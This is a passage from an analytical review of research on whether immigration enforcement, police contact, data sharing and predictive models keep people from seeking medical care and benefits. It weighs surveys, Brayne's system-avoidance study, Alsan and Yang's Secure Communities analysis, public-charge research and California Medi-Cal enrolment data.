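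The effects of data sharing are hard to separate from those of arrests in these accounts. Two undocumented mothers in the Boston area told the *Globe* that they came to fear hospitals after people they knew were detained while seeking medical help. Their children have missed several appointments, including follow-ups for an eight-year-old's skin condition. The article also says that no arrests had been recorded at medical facilities, so officers may have detained these people on the way, or the story may have changed as people retold it.

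In Chelsea, near Boston, people with symptoms as serious as chest pain have gone to a community clinic, and many refuse to go on to a hospital even when the staff urge them to. The clinic also keeps records, so these patients are presumably avoiding the hospital itself rather than its record-keeping. Calls to a help line to cancel insurance are better evidence of a fear of data sharing, because callers don't risk meeting an officer. But the callers in 2025 had heard about raids as well as data transfers. They almost certainly weren't reacting to ELITE's address scores, which 404 Media didn't describe until 2026, and nobody quoted in either article mentions a score.

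Andrew Cohen, a lawyer at Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts, told NPR that the government probably already has enrolled people's details, so staying enrolled "may be no additional risk" for them. Someone who cancels may therefore lose care without becoming much harder to find. Nobody knows how many people have cancelled to avoid being found. Membership of Massachusetts's Medicaid programme fell by 6% in the year to October 2025, but that figure includes citizens, and the programme does not track why people leave.

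### Asking about a model directly

Two research teams have asked families what they think of predictive models in child welfare. One team, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers, and reported the results in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019). The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to Toi Āria, a partner in the project. Participants' general distrust of the existing system contributed a good deal to their discomfort with algorithms. The team recommended greater transparency and better communication. Two of its members, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped develop the Allegheny screening tool.

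For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency and asked whether such models should exist at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of CPS. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes and 5 agreed. One parent said that the stigma of a risk label leads communities to "hide in their struggles" when they need support. Another parent's story was about the agency and would be just as frightening without any software. She called a domestic violence hotline for help, and CPS then investigated her and removed her child.

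Some of these participants already knew about such models. Two were doctoral students who studied public algorithms, and one administrator brought up another predictive tool in Allegheny County. Each workshop opened with ten minutes on how the models work, so it is unclear how many of the parents had heard of them before. Stapleton and colleagues write that the sessions barely changed anyone's views. However, they report in their appendix that 19 people went from neutral to disagreeing that predictive tools would improve outcomes, the same number as disagreed in the main results. Unless the appendix contains an error, much of the opposition may have formed during the workshop.

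Stapleton and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had skipped an appointment because of a score, so the workshops are better evidence of how parents react to hearing about a model than of what they did before hearing about it.

Brown and colleagues had proposed clearer explanations, but Stapleton and colleagues' participants asked for strict rules on how agencies may use data and more say over the decisions. When one administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", others said they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model. Many cared more about who was doing the labelling and what would follow. If most parents feel the same way, explaining the score more clearly will do little to help those who fear the agency that uses it.

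## What surveys show about missed care and police contact

Surveys can estimate how many people avoid care, which interviews can't. Some ask people directly whether fear kept them away. Others only record whether a person has had trouble with the police and whether they have missed care, so researchers have to infer whether the first led to the second.

### Asking immigrants about avoidance

KFF and the *New York Times* surveyed 1,805 immigrants online, by phone and on paper, in six languages, between 28 August and 20 October 2025. KFF (2025) counts any adult born outside the US as an immigrant, so naturalised citizens make up 59% of the population the survey represents. It calls 151 respondents "likely undocumented" because they said they were not citizens and had neither a green card nor a valid work or student visa.

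KFF asked immigrants how concerned they were about "health officials, hospitals, or health care providers sharing patients' immigration status" with ICE or the border agency. Overall, 51% were concerned, including 28% who were very concerned and 23% who were somewhat concerned. Among likely undocumented immigrants, the total was 78%, according to KFF's (2025) health report on the same survey.

Fourteen percent of respondents also said that they or a family member had avoided seeking medical care since January "because of concerns about drawing attention to someone's immigration status". Among likely undocumented respondents, the share was 48%, with a margin of error of 10 points because the group is small.

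The 14% combines respondents who had avoided care themselves (7%) with those who had a relative who did (9%), and some people reported both, so it is not the share of immigrants who avoided care. If a grandmother won't go to hospital, any of her grown children who took the survey could report it.

In a different part of the questionnaire, KFF asked whether people had skipped or postponed care for any reason in the past 12 months, and 29% had, up from 22% in 2023. Of those, 63% named cost or lack of insurance as a reason, 42% couldn't find a suitable time or place, and 19% were concerned about their own or a relative's immigration status. So about 5% of all immigrant adults said they had skipped or postponed care over immigration status, and 18% over cost or lack of insurance. Sampling error could explain the difference between the 5% and the 7%. Some people may also have avoided a check-up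 without thinking of it as skipping care.

Fear seems to matter more for children's care than for adults'. Fourteen percent of immigrant parents said a child had missed or delayed care because of immigration concerns, compared with 12% who named cost. Among likely undocumented parents, 43% named immigration concerns. Most children of immigrants are US-born citizens, so much of this missed care affects citizens. The children's figures may be higher partly because KFF asked every parent about each reason, but asked adults why they had skipped their own care only if they had already said they did.

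### Worry without avoidance

Many more people worry about data sharing than avoid care. Even if everyone who reported avoiding care was also worried about sharing, nearly three-quarters of the worried (37 of 51 percentage points) would have reported no avoidance by themselves or their family. Among the likely undocumented, it would be 30 of 78 points. These are minimums, because some of those who avoided care may not have been worried about sharing. KFF reasonably suggests that concern about sharing may be part of the reason people avoid care, but the published figures don't show whether the same people reported both.

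Some of the "concern" is probably disapproval of a policy. KFF (2026) asked 1,343 US adults a similar question in February and March 2026. It found that 59% were concerned about health providers and officials sharing patients' immigration status, including 86% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Most of these people had no personal reason to fear ICE. Some of the naturalised citizens in the 2025 survey were presumably also giving an opinion about the government.

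Other people are afraid but go anyway because they need the care. P., the mother who told NPR that she kept her daughter on Medicaid because there was no other option, would count as worried but not as having stayed away. In terms of the rule, her *p* went up, but *b* was still larger than *p* × *L*.

The survey could also understate avoidance, because people hiding from the government are less likely to answer a stranger's questions about their immigration status, even when offered a $10 gift card.

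In KFF's survey, the share who said they or a relative had avoided church or other community spaces was also 14%. Churches keep few records that would interest ICE, so if people mainly feared records, they should have avoided clinics more. The equal shares suggest that many feared meeting an officer. Soon after taking office, the Trump administration had dropped a policy protecting hospitals, schools and places of worship from immigration enforcement, so officers could turn up at any of them. The comparison is rough, because someone who goes to church every week has more chances to skip it than someone who sees a doctor once a year.

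Benefit applications are a better guide to fear of records, because applicants have to hand over personal details. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of immigrants who had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care for fear of drawing attention to someone's immigration status rose from 8% to 12%. Among the likely undocumented, it rose from 27% to 46%. In 2023, two years before CMS began sending Medicaid data to ICE, both shares were already more than half their 2025 levels. Arrests and data sharing both increased as the shares rose, and the survey can't separate their effects.

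Forty-two percent of likely undocumented respondents also said they had stopped taking part in such a programme since January 2025. That share is surprisingly high for people who cannot get federally funded health coverage. Many were probably referring to their children's benefits or to state programmes.

The survey took place after the first news of Medicaid data sharing but before CMS's formal notice. KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families' Fears* (2025) predicted that the notice would deter more people, but no later round has tested this. KFF did not ask about ELITE or any other software.

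### Requests for documents in California

The California Health Interview Survey asks immigrants whether, in the past 12 months, anyone has asked them for a Social Security number, or proof of citizenship or legal status, when they tried to get medical services or enrol in school. Yoo (2026), in *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care*, pooled the answers of 21,133 immigrant adults from 2019 to 2022. About 16% said yes, including 22% of noncitizens and 12% of naturalised citizens.

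After Yoo adjusted for age, sex, education, income, citizenship, English and survey year, people who had faced such a request were more likely to have delayed or gone without care they needed (19.7% against 13.6%). They were no less likely to have a usual place to go for care. Yoo reasons that one request is unlikely to end a standing relationship with a clinic but can easily make someone put off a visit.

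If the requests caused the whole gap, they would lead about 1% of California's 9.5 million immigrant adults, or some 90,000 people a year, to delay or forgo care. That estimate is probably too high, because Yoo did not adjust for health or insurance. People who are often ill have more chances both to be asked for documents and to delay care. Uninsured patients are likely to get more questions about eligibility, and they are also more likely to delay care because of the cost.

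Noncitizens were about as likely as naturalised citizens to delay care (14.7% against 14.5%), though they had more to fear from immigration officers. This is some evidence against the idea that fear about status explains the gap. A more direct test would be whether requests had a stronger link to missed care among noncitizens, which Yoo did not report. Only about one in ten people approached took the survey, and Yoo says the data cannot establish causation.

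A clinic's request for documents comes before any record sharing, and the patient may not know who else will see the information. Some patients may have feared that it would reach ICE, and others may have left because they didn't have the documents with them.

### Brayne's test

Brayne tested the idea of system avoidance using the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), a survey unrelated to immigration. It began with US schoolchildren in the mid-1990s and has interviewed the same people several times since. Brayne mainly used the answers that 15,170 of them gave in the early 2000s, when they were 18 to 26.

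She first sorted them by their most serious contact with the criminal justice system. About 81% had none, 8.5% had been stopped and questioned by police but not arrested, 5% had been arrested, 5% had been convicted, and 1% (184 people) had been in jail or prison. She then looked at whether they had gone without medical care in the past year when they thought they needed it.

A simple comparison of these groups would be misleading, because the things that get people arrested can also keep them from seeing a doctor. Brayne therefore adjusted for factors including age, sex, race, education, general health and health insurance. She also adjusted for self-reported drug use, theft, violence and impulsiveness, which few surveys ask about.

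After these adjustments, people with any contact had 31% higher odds of going without needed care. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Brayne puts the chance of missing care at 22% for people with no contact, and 31% higher odds would raise that to about 27%. Her article gives 30%, which the odds ratio does not support, so a gap of about 5 percentage points is the safer estimate. A separate analysis, which paired people who had been arrested, convicted or incarcerated with otherwise similar people, found a gap of 4 points.

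Brayne also followed the same people to a later interview, around 2008. Those who went from no contact to an arrest, conviction or jail term had 48% higher odds of missing needed care. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as their upbringing. But a man who starts drinking heavily may get arrested and stop seeing his doctor, and Brayne could adjust for such changes only as far as the survey recorded them. The missed care may also have come first, since someone who can't get treatment for psychosis may end up in a police cell as a result.

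The table gives Brayne's odds ratios for each level of contact, compared with no contact. A ratio of 1.33 means 33% higher odds, and an asterisk marks a result that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Most serious contact | Went without needed care | No bank account | Neither in school nor working | Did not volunteer | Not in a religious group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.33* | 0.94 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
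| Arrested | 1.29* | 1.29* | 1.30* | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Convicted | 1.33* | 1.54* | 1.30* | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| Incarcerated | 1.10 | 1.51* | 2.18* | 0.73 | 1.41 |

### Churches and volunteering

Brayne's argument depends heavily on the last two columns, which show no statistically significant link between criminal justice contact and involvement in churches or volunteer groups. People who avoid hospitals and banks because they distrust institutions in general, or because their lives are chaotic, should also be missing from churches and volunteer groups. Brayne therefore concluded that people were withdrawing specifically from places that keep formal records.

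This check was clever, but it has several weaknesses. People can go without *needed* care only if they need care. Those who get into trouble with the police may have more injuries and illnesses than Brayne's measure of general health captured, and so more chances to miss care. Missing choir practice doesn't depend on a need in this way.

The religious comparison is also less clear than it looks. The odds of not being in a religious group rise with each level of contact, reaching 1.41 for people who had been incarcerated, which is higher than their figure for missed care. None of these results is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the effect is zero. Brayne also adjusted for regular church attendance in this analysis. If an arrest leads someone to stop going to church, the adjustment would hide much of the withdrawal she was looking for.

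The survey question on volunteering covered "community service work", which courts also impose as a sentence. Brayne does not mention excluding court-ordered work, so some people with convictions who were counted as volunteers may have been required to do it.

### No rise with more serious contact

The odds of avoiding medical care were 33% higher both for people whom the police had only stopped and for people with convictions. Brayne had expected people with more serious contact to avoid institutions more, and takes this result to mean that even light contact can have serious consequences.

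This result is odd if people are afraid of being caught. Someone who is stopped once and let go usually has no outstanding warrant, while a man on parole can be sent back to prison, so his *L* is much larger. But his parole officer already has his address, so a visit to the doctor may hardly raise his *p*. Goffman also reported that people with no pending case worried that the police would find some reason to hold them. The incarcerated group had only 184 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% lower odds to 56% higher. When Brayne followed people over time, incarceration had the largest link to missed care (59% higher odds, against 36% for arrest).

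All of this could reconcile the flat pattern with the theory, but the same pattern would appear if people who get stopped by the police differ from others in some way that the survey missed. The odds rise more clearly with the seriousness of the contact for work, where an employer can reject someone because of a record. They also rise for bank accounts, which people without a wage have less use for. Exclusion could therefore also explain the results that depend most on the seriousness of the contact.

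Nobody asked these young adults whether they were afraid of surveillance, so Brayne inferred it from the institutions they were missing from. They answered in the early 2000s, when Operation Talon was under way but Allegheny County's screening tool and ELITE did not exist. Her results are evidence about people who have had contact with the police and courts, but she did not test the effect of record sharing or of a model. As Brayne points out, the survey probably lost touch with some of the people who were trying hardest to stay out of the records, which would make her estimates too low.

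### Later studies of police contact

Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, returned to Add Health data to see who avoids institutions. They found avoidance among all men with criminal justice contact, and little evidence that it varied by place. Goffman's fieldwork suggests it would occur mostly among Black and Latino men in heavily policed, segregated neighbourhoods, so the behaviour may be more widespread than the theory assumed. But if fear of surveillance causes avoidance, it is strange that living in a more heavily watched neighbourhood made so little difference.

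They also found that some men respond to the police by getting more involved in public life. Low-level contact was associated with activism among all men, and men of colour with contact were more likely to volunteer than white men. This weakens Brayne's use of volunteering as a comparison, because if police contact makes some people withdraw and others join a campaign, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

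In *System avoidance and social isolation*, Carbonaro (2022) used the same survey, with 12,016 respondents, to examine whether avoidance could help explain why people the police have stopped tend to have worse health. He concluded that it might, and that women were more likely than men to show both avoidance and poor health after police contact. But people in poor health also have more care to miss, so poor health could lead to missed care rather than result from it. Because Carbonaro, Brayne, and Remster and Kramer all drew on Add Health, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate surveys would be.

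Pires de Vasconcelos (2024), in *Avoiding Healthcare After Doing Time*, used different data, from Black families in Georgia and Iowa. She suspected that bad experiences with doctors, including racism, might explain why people who had been in jail or prison avoided medical care. But among 539 people averaging about 29 years old, the link between incarceration and avoiding care remained after she adjusted for such experiences. She also found the link among roughly 500 older people, nearly all women, with an average age of 56, which makes youth a less likely explanation for the earlier results.

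Her measure of avoidance is rather loose, however. For the younger group, it combined how strongly people agreed with two statements: that they tried to go for regular check-ups, and that they tried to take good care of their health. Someone who smokes and eats badly could therefore score as avoiding medical care.

In *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025) used a long-running study of mothers and fathers to examine whether parents withdrew from formal institutions after recent contact with the criminal justice system, child support enforcement or child protective services. Withdrawal was greater among parents with their own criminal justice involvement, fathers at risk of child support enforcement, and mothers with child protection contact.

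The finding about mothers goes further than Fong's interviews in Providence, where fear of CPS rarely led mothers to avoid a service altogether. But CPS contact often comes with poverty, illness or a violent partner, any of which can make appointments harder to keep. Fathers who owe child support have a more obvious reason than fear of arrest to avoid payroll jobs and banks, since the state can take money from their wages and accounts. They may only be protecting that money.

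Dwyer Emory and Sementilli also tested whether one parent's contact affected the other. Mothers were less engaged with institutions when the father had a recent conviction or jail term. Fathers' engagement showed no link to the mother's record, and neither parent's engagement was linked to the other's contact with CPS or child support. This is much weaker evidence of spillover than KFF found among immigrant families. One parent's child support debt gives the other little reason to avoid a doctor, whereas a parent's deportation could take away a child's home.

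Studies of narrower groups disagree about which kinds of care people miss. *Negative illness feedbacks* reports that heavy police frisking reduces emergency department use. *Associations between police harassment and distrust in and reduced access to healthcare* suggests that people may prefer emergency departments to a regular doctor, partly because they expect emergency departments to have less of a formal history on file. That expectation may be wrong, since hospitals still take a name and address for billing.

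*Structural Vulnerability and Police Interaction among Women Who Use Drugs*, a Baltimore study, covered two categories of policing. Women who struggled to get medicines they needed were about twice as likely as other women to report one of the two categories rather than neither, and about five times as likely to report both. Trouble getting healthcare in general had no clear link to either category. Fear could explain the missing medicines, but women with unstable lives may also meet the police more often and miss more prescriptions.

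### Asking former prisoners for their reasons

Brayne had called for research that looked at the mechanism directly. For *Bounded Engagement and Institutional Interdependency*, Denver, Navarro and Brunson (2026) interviewed 97 people in Massachusetts who had spent at least a year in a prison or county facility. They asked why people did or didn't use the same kinds of institution that Brayne had studied (medical care, banks and formal jobs).

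Of the 97 people, 98% used medical care and 88% had a regular primary care doctor. Emergency room visits did not count. By comparison, 59% used an ordinary bank and 31% had a formal job. Only two people used neither medical care nor an ordinary bank and had no formal job.

People without a bank account mostly said they had too little money to keep in one, lacked identification, or still owed money to a previous bank. Some avoided banks because they didn't want the state to take their wages. This is system avoidance in Brayne's sense, but it was rare and limited to institutions through which the state could take the money. Denver and colleagues found nobody who avoided the doctor because of a debt.

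The two people who used none of the three show how easily a survey could mislead. One, whom the researchers call Aaron, had no doctor, formal job or bank account. He had run up debts with several banks years before, and they wouldn't take him back. He had good reason to hide, since he was making $1,200 or more a month selling drugs, but he was living in a sober home under supervision, received food stamps, and had made three trips to the vehicle registry to get a state identity card.

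Raymond needed dental work and wanted mental health care. He knew of a free clinic that didn't ask for identification, but he didn't like going to that part of town because it had "everything that signifies incarceration". He was avoiding the area rather than the clinic's files. In Brayne's data, both men would probably have looked like people avoiding surveillance.

Massachusetts is an unusually easy place to get care after prison. Since 2015, the state has enrolled eligible prisoners in Medicaid in the 30 days before release. All but two of the participants had health insurance. Denver and colleagues argue that if former prisoners avoided care mainly because they feared records, making it easier to get should not bring them in. The high figure therefore suggests that paperwork and cost explain much of the missed care elsewhere. They could not test this directly because they had no comparison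 group in a state without such a programme.

The 98% contradicts Brayne less than it seems to. She asked whether people had missed care they needed at any time in the past year, and a man with a regular doctor could still have missed some. Denver and colleagues also recruited 42 of their participants through a city office for former prisoners, and all of them came to a university campus for recorded interviews of at least 90 minutes. People who avoid institutions would be hard to find this way, although the researchers tried to reach them through flyers, local radio and word of mouth.

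Most of the participants (59%) were also still under supervision, so they had little to lose by giving a clinic their address.

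## Natural experiments in benefits and health coverage

People who have reason to fear the authorities differ from other people in many ways, and a survey can adjust for only some of these differences. Economists have tried to address this by studying changes in enforcement that reached some places before others, or threatened some groups and not others, and comparing how take-up changed across those places or groups. They call such a change a natural experiment because it resembles a trial a researcher might have designed.

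### Comparing changes

Suppose a county introduces a new enforcement programme during a recession, and food stamp use among its Hispanic citizens rises from 20% to 21%. In a similar county without the programme, use rises from 20% to 24%. The smaller rise in the first county suggests that the programme kept some people from using food stamps.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the programme | 20% | 21% | +1 point |
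| County without it | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

The last figure, the difference-in-differences estimate, suggests that the programme kept 3 in every 100 Hispanic citizens off food stamps, even though use went up. The estimate is right only if use would have changed by the same amount in both counties without the programme, an assumption economists call "parallel trends". They can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether use changed by similar amounts in the two counties in earlier years.

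Even then, something else may have affected the first county at the same time, such as the closure of a benefits office, which would probably have reduced use among white citizens too. If white citizens' use fell by 1 point relative to the other county, a researcher can subtract that from the 3 and estimate the programme's effect at 2 points. This method, called a triple difference, can still go wrong if some other event affected Hispanic residents more than white ones in the same counties at the same time.

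### Secure Communities

When American police book someone they have arrested, they usually send the person's fingerprints to the FBI to check for a criminal record. Under the Secure Communities programme, the FBI automatically passed the prints to DHS, which compared them with a database that covered past immigration violators, visa applicants, foreign travellers and some people who had since become citizens. If there was a match and ICE had grounds to deport the person, it sent the jail a "detainer", a request to hold them for up to 48 hours. ICE could then deport someone whom the police would otherwise have released, perhaps because prosecutors had dropped the case.

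Officers had previously found such people by interviewing prisoners in fewer than 15% of local jails and prisons. ICE switched on the automatic check county by county between 27 October 2008 and 22 January 2013. The rollout took so long partly because many counties had no digital fingerprint scanners. By the time DHS suspended the programme in November 2014, it had produced 2.2 million matches and more than 380,000 removals from the country. The Trump administration restarted it in January 2017.

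In a podcast interview, Probable Causation's *Episode 95* (2023), the economist Marcella Alsan said Secure Communities was "best described as a data sharing program". It did not score people, and it drew its records from arrests, so giving up food stamps did not keep a person's fingerprints out of the system.

Still, a citizen with an undocumented husband had some reason to hesitate before applying for food stamps. The application form routinely asks for the name, citizenship status and Social Security number of everyone in the household, including people who aren't applying. States then check immigration status with DHS to prevent benefit fraud. Almost all states told applicants that their information would not go to ICE, but applicants had to decide whether to believe that assurance.

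### The study of Hispanic citizens

*Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) used the county-by-county rollout of Secure Communities to test whether it reduced take-up of food stamps and SSI among Hispanic citizens. ICE can't deport citizens, so any fall would be a spillover effect. Both benefit programmes exclude undocumented people, which makes them well suited to detecting this effect.

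In their July 2019 revision, Alsan and Yang used the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2006 to 2016. They looked at households headed by a citizen who hadn't finished high school, because these were more likely to qualify for benefits and to have non-citizen relatives. Some non-citizens claim to be citizens in surveys, so they treated people as citizens only if they were born in the US, or were naturalised and had lived there for at least ten years.

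They then combined three comparisons: Hispanic households with white households, counties that had joined the programme with counties that hadn't yet, and the period before joining with the period after. They used Black households as a check. About 93% of detainers were for Hispanic people, so a similar-sized effect among Black households would have suggested another cause.

Counties near the Mexican border and counties with many Hispanic residents tended to join early, so the rollout wasn't random. Alsan and Yang's sample of 2,759 counties excludes the border counties, along with Massachusetts, New York and Illinois, whose governors had tried to withdraw.

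Food stamp use among the Hispanic households fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to white households, from a starting level of about 21%, so roughly one in ten households that would otherwise have used food stamps dropped out or never applied. SSI use fell by 1.6 points from 5.3%, a 30% drop. Black households showed no significant change in either programme. Hispanic and white households had followed similar paths in the five years before a county joined. The gap then widened, reaching 5.6 points for food stamps after four years.

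Alsan and Yang also gave each county a made-up start date, using only data from before the real one, and repeated the analysis 500 times. The real food stamp effect was larger than 98% of the fake ones, and the SSI effect was larger than 96%.

The estimated fall in SSI use is harder to believe at its full size, which by the fourth year was 3.8 points, or 72% of the starting level. SSI is the only income for nearly three-fifths of the people who receive it. They have more to lose by leaving than people on food stamps do, so under the rule *b* > *p* × *L* they should be among the last to leave. Part of the estimated fall came from white households, whose SSI use rose by 0.6 points when a county joined. Hispanic use fell by only about 1 point in absolute terms.

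Some people may also have kept their benefits but stopped reporting them in a government survey. Alsan and Yang checked this for food stamps by comparing the survey with official counts in four states, and found that under-reporting hadn't grown. They couldn't do the same for SSI because there are no official counts by ethnicity, so the food stamp result deserves more trust.

### How the estimates changed between drafts

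In their first public draft, from June 2018, Alsan and Yang paired food stamps with a different programme, subsidised health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. They estimated that food stamp use fell by 2.3 points and that, without Secure Communities, 22% more eligible Hispanic people would have signed up for the insurance. News coverage reported the 22% figure, including Route Fifty's *Why Crackdown Fears May Keep Legal Immigrants From Food Stamps* (2018).

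The insurance estimate needed a different method because the plans went on sale only after every county had joined Secure Communities. It compared places where ICE had issued many detainers with places where it had issued few. By the 2019 revision, an estimate for SSI had replaced it. Alsan told Probable Causation that too little time had passed between the launch of the plans and the end of Secure Communities. She said the question was still open, so the 22% estimate is not reliable.

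The food stamp figure barely changed. In June 2023, after the *Review of Economics and Statistics* had accepted the article, Alsan reported declines of 2.1 points for food stamps and 1.7 points for SSI. The journal published the article in 2024.

### Six tests for fear

A drop in take-up could have causes other than fear, so Alsan and Yang looked for signs that people were afraid. They found that Google searches for terms such as "deportation" and "abogados de inmigración" (immigration lawyers) rose by about 25% after the programme started in an area. This shows that people had noticed the programme, though some of those searching may have been journalists or just curious.

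The other five tests measured whether take-up fell further where people had more to fear. The table shows how much each condition changed the fall in take-up among Hispanic citizens.

| Condition in the area | Food stamps | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| All detainers were for minor offences, rather than none | 5.7 points larger | 2.6 points larger, but possibly chance |
| Fear of deportation, measured in polls, rose by one standard deviation more | 1.7 points larger | 0.9 points larger |
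| A sanctuary policy was in force | 3.6 points smaller | No significant difference |
| Puerto Ricans and Cubans made up 10 points more of the Hispanic population | 0.3 points smaller | 0.4 points smaller |
| Non-citizens made up 10 points more of the Hispanic population | 0.5 points larger | 0.5 points larger |

The row on Puerto Ricans and Cubans is a good test of whether fear of deportation explains the effect. Puerto Ricans are citizens by birth, and Cubans at the time faced little risk of deportation, so a family living among them would know fewer people whom ICE could deport. There is no obvious reason that a general collapse of trust in government would be weaker in these areas.

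Sanctuary cities limit their cooperation with ICE, here by refusing to honour its detainers. Food stamp use fell by 2.5 points elsewhere, but the change in sanctuary cities was 3.6 points higher, enough to offset that fall. Alsan and Yang write in their introduction that the programme had almost no detectable effect in sanctuary cities. Their results support this for food stamps but not for SSI, which fell at least as much there as elsewhere.

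The food stamp result helps separate the effect of data matching from the effect of enforcement. Police in sanctuary cities still sent every fingerprint to the FBI, and DHS still ran it against its database. Only the handover at the jail was different. People seem to have responded to whether a match led to a deportation, because if the matching itself had kept them away from food stamps, it should have done so in sanctuary cities too.

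The SSI result goes in the opposite direction, possibly because a federal agency runs the program and a city's promises don't bind that agency. Cities with these policies may also have differed in other ways, such as giving immigrants more help applying for benefits. *State sanctuary policies and the immigration enforcement activities across US counties*, a later study of whole states, found no statistically significant change in Medicaid or food stamp use.

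### Objections to the fear explanation

Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, gave Route Fifty a simpler explanation for falling food stamp numbers, saying "It might be fewer people." This is a serious objection to any study that counts recipients. It applies less to Alsan and Yang, who measured the share of households using a benefit, and only among households headed by citizens. Departures would lower that share only if the families who left were more likely than others to claim the benefit. Alsan and Yang found no sign that Hispanic residents had moved between states more often or that those who remained were better off.

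Another possibility is that people lost touch with the friends and relatives who would have told them how to apply. If so, families that had claimed before should have been largely unaffected, because they already knew how. Alsan and Yang checked this in a smaller survey that follows the same families over many years, and found very large falls among past claimants. But the estimates can't be right, because they show SSI use falling by 112.9 percentage points from a starting level of 49%. Past claimants probably did drop out, since the direction is clear, but the estimates are useless for measuring how many.

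Alsan and Yang found a similar fall when they left out families with a non-citizen member. Fear of what the form would reveal does not easily explain this result, because the remaining families had nobody at home to expose. They may have worried about relatives living elsewhere, or heard in the neighbourhood that applying was dangerous without knowing why. This would still be a chilling effect, but a clearer promise about how the agency uses household data might not do much to reverse it.

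Enforcement can also raise take-up. In their first draft, Alsan and Yang cite a finding by Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues that tougher enforcement left more unauthorised parents in poverty and that these parents claimed more food stamps for their American children. A parent who loses a job because of a raid needs food more urgently, so *b* rises along with *p*. The net change in take-up can therefore understate how many people stayed away out of fear.

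### Children's Medicaid in the 1990s

The economist Tara Watson had already studied a more direct kind of avoidance, in which the parent who fills in the form is the one at risk. In *Inside the Refrigerator* (2010; journal version 2014), she found that stronger federal immigration enforcement reduced Medicaid enrolment among the children of non-citizens, even children who were citizens and entitled to coverage.

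Parents of healthy children reacted most. This fits the rule, because insurance is worth less to a family that doesn't expect to need a doctor soon. The pattern also suggests that families lose preventive care first, and that the number of lost enrolments may overstate the immediate harm to health.

Watson's study also examined the drop in non-citizens' Medicaid use around the time of the 1996 welfare reform. Many researchers had blamed the reform for frightening people who remained eligible, but Watson found that a rise in immigration enforcement in the same period could explain up to 75% of the relative decline. If arrests rise in the year a new data system starts, researchers could easily make the same mistake and blame the system for a decline that the arrests caused.

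She studied enforcement activity, so her result doesn't show how parents would react if Medicaid itself passed their addresses to immigration officers.

### Fear of losing a green card

Some people avoid benefits even though they have no need to hide. US law lets officials refuse a green card to anyone they think likely to become a "public charge", someone who depends too heavily on government support. From 1999, claiming cash welfare could count against an applicant, but claiming food stamps or ordinary Medicaid could not. In September 2018, the Trump administration proposed counting both, along with housing aid.

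Green card applicants voluntarily give the government their names and addresses. They fear that an official will deny their application because of a benefit record, not that the record will help officers find them. In the rule, *L* is the lost green card and *p* is the chance that claiming the benefit changes the decision. Studies of public charge are therefore good evidence that people avoid records that officials may hold against them, but they provide little evidence about systems for locating people.

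In *Putting out the 'Unwelcome Mat'*, Barofsky, Vargas and colleagues looked at people to whom the proposal didn't apply. They started with a programme the proposal left out, WIC, which provides food for pregnant women, new mothers and children under five. Using monthly figures from California and Washington state, they found that after the announcement WIC enrolment fell more in counties with a high share of non-citizens than in those with a low share.

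Births may have been falling faster in the first group of counties, which would produce the same pattern. The second comparison, which uses Minnesota data on food stamp enrolment by citizenship, is less open to this objection. About 95% of the non-citizens were probably exempt from the rule because they were refugees, had asylum or already held green cards. Non-citizens' enrolment still dropped sharply relative to citizens' when the rule was announced. The rule didn't take effect until February 2020, so for more than a year people were reacting to a proposal.

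Not all of them were misinformed. A draft leaked in February 2018 included WIC, so a mother who left the programme that spring had, as far as anyone could know, read the government's intentions correctly. Confusion did play a part later. In a December 2019 survey that Barofsky and colleagues cite, 66% of adults in immigrant families were confident that they understood the rule, but only 23% knew that it didn't apply to citizenship applications.

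Barofsky and colleagues go further and conclude that the administration intended to drive exempt people away. Enrolment data can't show intent.

Other studies found similar declines with less precise timing. Boston University's *SNAP Participation among Noncitizen Children Plummeted during Trump Era* reports a fall in food stamp use among children in families of mixed immigration status, compared with citizen children whose parents were born in the US. The study period included the public charge proposal and tougher enforcement. In a survey, 9.6% of adults in immigrant families with children said someone in the family had avoided public health insurance for fear of losing a future green card. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* cites this figure and notes that the office, which advises Congress on costs, has included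 chilling effects in a Medicaid estimate.

The rule was gone by 2021. The second Trump administration proposed a broader replacement in autumn 2025 and made it final in 2026, to take effect in September, according to the Foundation for Child Development's *An all-out assault requires an all-in response*. Anyone studying Medicaid enrolment in late 2025 has to account for the proposal.

### California in 2025

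Researchers can follow enrolment among undocumented people more closely in California than elsewhere. The state had opened full coverage under Medi-Cal, its version of Medicaid, to undocumented adults on low incomes, and it publishes enrolment in these "expansion" programmes separately. In June 2026, *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, a brief from UCLA's Latino Policy and Politics Institute, compared these programmes with the rest of Medi-Cal.

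Enrolment of adults in the expansion programmes grew to nearly 1.45 million by the middle of 2025, then fell to about 1.38 million by December. ICE arrests in the state more than tripled in June, to over 3,200 a month. Expansion enrolment fell 4.8% in the second half of the year, compared with 2.3% among other adults.

The brief divides the enrolment loss of about 70,000 people into three parts. Expansion enrolment would have fallen by 33,400 if it had followed the trend in the rest of Medi-Cal. Arrests could account for up to 13,700 more, on the generous assumption that every eligible person arrested had been enrolled. The remaining 22,900 are about a third of the loss and 1.6% of the people enrolled in June. The institute says this remainder is consistent with a chilling effect, but that its descriptive analysis can't establish the cause.

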